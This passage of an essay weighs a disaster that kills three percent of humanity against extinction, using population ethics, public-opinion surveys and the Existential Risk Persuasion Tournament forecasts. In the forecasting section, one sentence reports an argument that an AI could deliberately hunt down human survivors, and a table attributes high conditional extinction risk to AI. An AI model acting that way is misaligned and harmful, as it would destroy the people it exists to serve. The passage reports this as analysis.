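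That is enough for a better reply, which Alexandrie and Eden mention in a footnote. The futures in which population grows until it reaches the limits of its resources may be unlikely, but some of them contain far more people than any others, so they could dominate an expected total. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a future with 10^16 lives and a 99 percent chance of one with 25 billion. The expected number of lives is

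0.01 × 10^16 + 0.99 × 25 billion ≈ 10^14

Nearly all of the expected value comes from the large but unlikely future. That future contributes more than the small one unless its probability is below about 1 in 400,000.

Thorstad would question whether even a small probability is justified. If humanity ran a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, Bostrom's future of a billion people at a time would contain an expected 4 billion lives, not 10^16, because it would almost certainly end early. With a risk of 0.1 percent a century, the figure is only about 10^12. The reply therefore works only if there is a real chance that humanity becomes almost perfectly safe and stays that way. Thorstad also shows that slower settlement of space weakens the case for reducing extinction risk. In one model, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. If they instead spent a thousand years developing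 each new planet before moving on, the yearly extinction risk would have to be about nine times lower for a safety programme to be worth its cost.

The reply seems sound, since it would be overconfident to put the chance of a very large future below 1 in 400,000. But it makes the three percent toll look smaller again compared with extinction. In the large futures that Alexandrie and Eden have in mind, resources limit the population, so it recovers from the three percent loss. With the same invented probabilities, the expected loss from a three percent toll would be about 740 million future lives, less than a hundred-thousandth of the expected loss from extinction. Depending on what someone believes about birth rates thousands of years from now, this disaster could thus be a thirty-third as bad as extinction or almost negligible by comparison, though 249 million people die in either case.

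### Whether new lives make up for deaths

The calculations above treat people as interchangeable contributions to a total. On the total view, this is the correct way to calculate the sum. If someone dies with forty years left to live, and a person who would not otherwise have existed lives forty equally good years, the total is unchanged.

Bostrom's 2003 paper assumes that extinction would cost each living person forty years of life on average. At that rate, if three percent of people died, they would lose about 10 billion years of life in total. About 133 million additional people, each living for 75 years, would make up for that loss. Even more people would have to be born to make up for the children the victims would have had.

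But these people have to be additional. The recovery argument relies on ordinary growth, and nearly all the babies born by 2030 would have been born without the disaster. If 69 million more people are born each year than die, with or without the disaster, that growth doesn't compensate for the deaths. This is why the world is still 257 million people short of its old path when it gets back to 8.30 billion. So replacement can't support the recovery argument even on the total view, the moral theory most favourable to it. Only a baby boom could offset the deaths, and with ten percent more births than usual, it would take about ten years to produce those 133 million people.

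On person-affecting views, new births can't make up for deaths. An outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, and a child born in 2028 does nothing for someone who died in 2026. These views also reverse Parfit's ranking, on which killing the last 1 percent of humanity is a greater loss than killing the first 99 percent. The first 99 percent are 8.2 billion people and the last 1 percent are 83 million, so on these views the first loss is about a hundred times as great. Extinction would be 33 times as bad as the death of three percent of humanity, only because it would kill 33 times as many people.

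Extinction still matters greatly on such a view. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even if creating happy people had no value, extinction would mean billions of premature deaths. Bostrom accepts that extinction would then be comparable to continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease. But he adds that if there is even a 1 percent chance that people alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, they could lose far more than forty years each. That would give them a strong interest in avoiding extinction, and also in rapid progress, because with delay they might die of old age first.

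Person-affecting views have serious trouble accounting for lasting damage. As Bostrom notes, almost any large event changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. If a disaster left the world of 2150 poor and badly governed, nearly everyone alive then would owe their existence to the disaster, so they could not say they would have been better off without it. On a strict person-affecting view, the disaster therefore did them no harm. The view accounts well for what happened to the 249 million, but it can fail to count a ruined future as a harm, even one that would be an existential catastrophe.

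Someone can reject replacement without accepting this. Many people think that the living have rights, and that adding up wellbeing means treating humanity as one large person who can accept a loss in one part of life for a gain in another. Individuals are separate, and nobody experiences the total. Parents whose child dies may later have another and be as happy as before, but the first child has still lost everything. Someone can believe this and also think that a poor, badly governed world in 2150 would be a bad outcome.

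Rights also make the cause of death matter in itself. If a volcano and a massacre killed the same number of people and had the same later effects, the total view would rank the outcomes as equally bad. On a view that includes rights, the massacre also wronged each victim. A defender of the total view can reply that it ranks outcomes and need not settle what people may do to one another. Ord similarly says that his own framework does not address personal freedoms or unbreakable rules. The reply is fair, but anyone who gives it concedes that restoring total wellbeing would not settle the moral question.

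One could also argue that a smaller population is no loss if it is still large enough. Parfit discusses the view that a greater quantity of happiness makes a period better only up to some limit. He thought most people believed something like this about the twentieth century. If 8 billion people are already above the limit, a lasting three percent reduction would be no loss, but extinction would still be a great loss.

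But Parfit argues that this theory fails in its simple form. Suffering in lives not worth living has no such limit, since it is just as bad for another person to be in agony however many others there are. Suppose that one person in every 10 billion has such a life and everyone else flourishes. If enough people lived in the same century, extra happiness would stop adding value while the suffering kept adding up, so their existence would be bad overall. If the same people lived in many different centuries, their existence would be good. Parfit finds this difference absurd. Even a repaired version of the theory would only explain why nobody need regret the smaller population, and would not excuse the deaths.

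### When a small share is a whole people

A disaster that killed 249 million people, more than the population of all but five countries, could spread the deaths evenly across nations or wipe out some nations entirely. If it killed three percent of every nation, every language and religion with many followers would survive. If it instead wiped out thirty nations of 8.3 million people each, *d* would still be 0.03, and the formula would still give a return to the previous level within four years.

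Bostrom recognises this kind of loss in his 2002 paper. He calls a risk terminal if it would annihilate its targets, or cripple them so badly that they could never live the sort of life they aspire to. A local event of this kind can therefore do to one people what an existential catastrophe would do to humanity. His examples are permanent enslavement and genocide that annihilates a people, and he notes that several American Indian nations suffered such genocide.

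Any measure that uses only the share of humanity killed fails to account for the loss of whole peoples. The near-destruction of Aboriginal Australians hardly changed world population, but for the peoples who disappeared the loss was complete. Having more children can repair such a loss only if the parents are survivors who can still pass on the language and way of life.

Whether the loss goes beyond the deaths of individuals depends on what has value. If only wellbeing counts, the end of a language is bad only because people suffer from it or miss out on what it would have given them. Ord allows that art, knowledge and achievements could have value in themselves, and Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions diversity as a possible component of the good. If diversity has value, destroying a people is worse than killing the same number of individuals in scattered places. That seems right, and it is a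 reason to care about how deaths are distributed, which neither *d* nor the time to recovery measures.

### Criticism of the "ripples" passage

Torres has criticized Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples", arguing that such language makes atrocities look trivial beside an imagined future. *Endgame Philosophy* records, however, that Torres once defined existential risk in similar terms, as losing the chance to use most of humanity's "cosmic endowment".

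*Endgame Philosophy* accuses Bostrom of "obvious callousness" and argues that his approach comes dangerously close to rationalising the suffering of oppressed peoples on the grounds that something of humanity always survives. The chapter objects especially to his use of a population graph on which the Holocaust barely appears. A single line for "humanity" doesn't show who died, or that some groups suffered far more than others. The chapter draws on the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who warned that talk of humanity in general can hide the difference between the hungry and those who have more than enough.

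To show how little attention human extinction received, Bostrom counted fewer than 50 papers on it in an academic database in 2013, compared with about 900 on dung beetles. *Endgame Philosophy* reports a 2020 search that found 7,166 papers on genocide, which suggests that scholars of existential risk mostly ignored a large body of relevant work. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte makes the related point that Indigenous peoples have already lived through ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation, the hardships that others now dread from climate change.

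Bostrom's defenders can answer that he was classifying disasters, not ranking them by how much they matter. In his 2002 paper, he warned against taking "endurable" to mean acceptable or minor. *Endgame Philosophy* concedes that he does not deny historic suffering. There is also good reason to have a separate term for the loss of humanity's whole future. If "existential catastrophe" covered every genocide and world war, people would need another term for extinction and permanent collapse.

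This answer defends the category but not the sentence about ripples. Bostrom wrote both that these disasters left humanity's future intact and that they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, which is a claim about size. By Thorstad's count, roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so the 70 million dead of the Second World War are about 0.07 percent of them. Bostrom's claim is true in that sense, but on the same scale almost nothing anyone has ever done is significant, and preventing the war would not have been either. A scale on which saving 70 million lives hardly counts may help describe the history of a species, but it is a poor guide to what matters.

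The critics are less convincing when they treat the definition itself as callous. Calling a catastrophe "not existential" does not imply that it is minor, just as recording an injury as "not fatal" does not imply that it is slight. But the critics are right that the label can affect what people do. In 2003 Bostrom told standard utilitarians to give their first four priorities to existential risk, which would leave little for preventing a genocide that posed no threat to humanity as a whole. For a reader who accepts that advice, "not existential" means "less urgent". Someone who gives weight to rights, to the people now alive or to the survival of particular peoples can use Bostrom's definition and still reject his priorities.

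## How people and forecasters judge such disasters

Parfit guessed that most people would disagree with him about how much worse extinction is than a war that kills 99 percent of humanity. Psychologists have since asked the public to make a similar comparison, and forecasters have estimated how likely a disaster is to kill a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone. Neither group has directly considered a toll of three percent.

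### Testing Parfit's guess

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 percent to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

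Other participants saw one of four altered versions:

- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras.
- **Sterility:** it leaves 80 or 100 percent of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
- **Reminder:** the text asks people to remember the long-term consequences, and adds that survivors could recover and have a long future.
- **Very good future:** if anyone survives, humanity regains its original size and lives for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

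The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
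| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures show the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. They exclude those who ranked the three outcomes differently, who made up 17 percent of the British sample and a third of the students in the basic version.

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people causes nearly as many deaths as one that kills everyone. They also think people neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws attention to them. The zebra results and the British sterility results fit this explanation. In the American sample, sterility raised the share by only ten points, which could be chance.

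Another possible reason is that some participants doubted humanity would recover. The basic version doesn't mention recovery, and if the population stayed 80 percent smaller permanently, even someone who cared only about the long-term future could reasonably choose the first gap. Such doubts would have some basis, because on the UN's projected path the population can't recover from a loss of more than about 19 percent. In the version with the reminder, participants are told that recovery is possible, and in the version with a very good future it is guaranteed. So greater confidence in recovery may explain part of the rise from 23 to 50 to 77 percent, along with more attention to the future and a better future to lose.

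After a quick reading of the study, The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked whether describing a perfect future was "a bit like leading the witness". It also questioned how much one can learn from quick hypothetical choices by people on a paid survey site, who probably don't represent the general public. Schubert and colleagues warn that the answers may not be people's considered views. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which may mean that reflection moves people towards Parfit's view.

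Even if it does, the study can't show that Parfit's view is correct. Three quarters of the British public rejected it and 86 percent of people focused on existential risk accepted it, but a majority in either group could be wrong about morality. The second group's high rate of acceptance is also unsurprising, since people who think extinction is uniquely bad have more reason to work on preventing it.

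The researchers asked how bad people thought the outcomes were, not whether either catastrophe was "existential", so someone could give the public's usual answer and still accept Bostrom's or Ord's definition. If most people judge disasters mainly by the deaths, they would presumably think the death of 249 million people terrible even if births soon restored the population, though this is an inference from answers about much larger tolls.

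### Later surveys

The two main results held in all three of the researchers' own non-specialist samples, but no other team seems to have published a repeat of the comparison. The closest later work is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), who ran five studies between 2022 and 2024 with 2,004 participants in the United States and 143 in China. They did not compare extinction with smaller catastrophes, but suggest that future research do so.

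Between 66 and 70 percent of respondents said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. Participants chose from a list of reasons why it would be bad, and gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the dying. The first two reasons concern more than the immediate deaths, which suggests that people do care about the future when they are prompted to think about it. This fits the effect of the reminder in the earlier study.

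The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is

0.05 × 8.3 billion = 415 million

That is more than a disaster certain to kill three percent of humanity would cause. Yet when Americans ranked eight issues facing society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said extinction would need to be 30 percent likely before preventing it became the top priority.

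Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, they first asked people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Asking this first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but people's priorities stayed the same. A short course on multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change them either. People may give priority to present suffering, or may doubt that anyone could find effective ways to prevent extinction. The probabilities they gave may also not reflect what they believe.

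There is good reason to distrust the probabilities people give for such disasters. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that in several online studies by Spencer Greenberg in 2017, the median estimate for extinction within fifty years ranged from 0.00001 to 1 percent, while the averages were between 11 and 18 percent. A few very high answers can produce that pattern. In another public survey, which accompanied the largest attempt so far to get careful forecasts of these disasters, people gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages.

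### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately forecasting events up to about two years ahead. Participants explained their forecasts in writing, debated them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid them for persuasive arguments and, on questions about the distant future, for predicting other participants' forecasts, since nobody could check the answers for decades.

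The tournament had separate questions about two kinds of event:

- **Catastrophe:** more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years.
- **Extinction:** the human population falls below 5,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 9 percent and of extinction at 1 percent, while experts put them at 20 and 6 percent. The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

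In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Karger, the institute's research director, describes both events as types of "existential catastrophe". Killing a tenth of humanity is not enough to meet the definitions of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves. His spoken remark was probably loose, but even specialists don't always use the term in its strict sense. People can therefore agree about a disaster's effects and still differ on whether to call it existential.

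The two groups argued for months, but few people changed their minds. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually concerned about these dangers. According to a comment on the announcement, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken an interest in existential risk. But superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, which may not prepare them well to judge unprecedented events.

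The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. This gives no clear reason to prefer either group's forecasts for 2100, and accuracy over three years may not carry over to eight decades. Karger warns that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

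### How often a catastrophe would become total

The two forecasts together imply how likely extinction is if a catastrophe happens. To fall from 8 billion to under 5,000 by 2100, the population would have to shrink by more than a sixth every year, so extinction this century would almost certainly involve a catastrophe. A forecaster's two answers therefore give

chance of extinction, given a catastrophe = chance of extinction / chance of catastrophe

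Dividing one group median by the other gives 1/9, or 11 percent, for superforecasters and 6/20, or 30 percent, for experts. These ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual thinks. The superforecasters' ratio also varies widely by cause, according to the medians reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given a catastrophe |
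|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Other causes without human involvement | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war and that even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated groups, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. The estimates for causes other than AI add up to a 5.85 percent chance of catastrophe and a 0.09 percent chance of extinction, so only about 1.5 percent of those catastrophes would end in extinction.

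The chances of extinction from the listed causes also add up to only 0.47 percent, less than half of the 1 percent that superforecasters gave for extinction from any cause. Medians need not add up to the total, and participants may have had other dangers in mind, but a gap that large suggests the 11 percent figure is shaky. Using the sums of the separate causes instead would give about 6 percent.

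Forecasts on the website Metaculus imply a higher figure of about 21 percent, based on an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe this century and a 3.7 percent chance of "near or complete" extinction. But Metaculus counts the loss of 95 percent of humanity within 25 years as near extinction, and a loss of that size today would leave about 415 million people alive.

These ratios all differ from *p*, the chance that a disaster destroys humanity's future. They leave out permanent dictatorship, and the tournament's ratios also leave out any collapse with more than 5,000 survivors. They all count some cases in which humanity's future might not be destroyed, since even a few thousand people could conceivably rebuild, as Hanson's hundred survivors do. They also include disasters that would kill everyone from the start, while the recovery argument concerns only disasters that begin smaller.

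### Three percent falls below both questions

A disaster that killed 249 million people would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament, because the threshold is more than three times as high. It would also leave about 8 billion people alive, so both questions would resolve "no". The Second World War probably killed about 3.1 percent of humanity over six years, so it would not have counted as a catastrophe either.

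The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) also considered a much smaller disaster, giving a 22 percent chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least a million people within ten years. The death of three percent of humanity would be about 250 times that minimum, which puts it in the wide gap between the two thresholds.

The tournament's forecasts still imply an upper limit on the chance of extinction given a disaster that kills at least three percent of humanity. Every disaster that kills more than 10 percent also kills more than three percent, so disasters above the lower threshold must be at least as likely. That chance therefore can't be higher than the 11 and 30 percent implied by the two groups' forecasts.

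It is probably much lower. If the pattern in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* held, with events ten times as deadly a tenth as frequent, the chance of at least one disaster that kills three percent or more between 2022 and 2100 would be roughly 40 percent. Dividing the forecasts of extinction by this figure gives

- superforecasters: 1/40 = 2.5 percent
- experts: 6/40 = 15 percent

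The 40 percent may be too high, because only one event since 1500 on that list killed three percent. But even these lower ratios are averages that include disasters that kill far more than three percent, and nearly all of the extinction risk must come from those. A disaster that stops at three percent could lead to extinction only by making some later event more likely, and no question in the tournament covered that.
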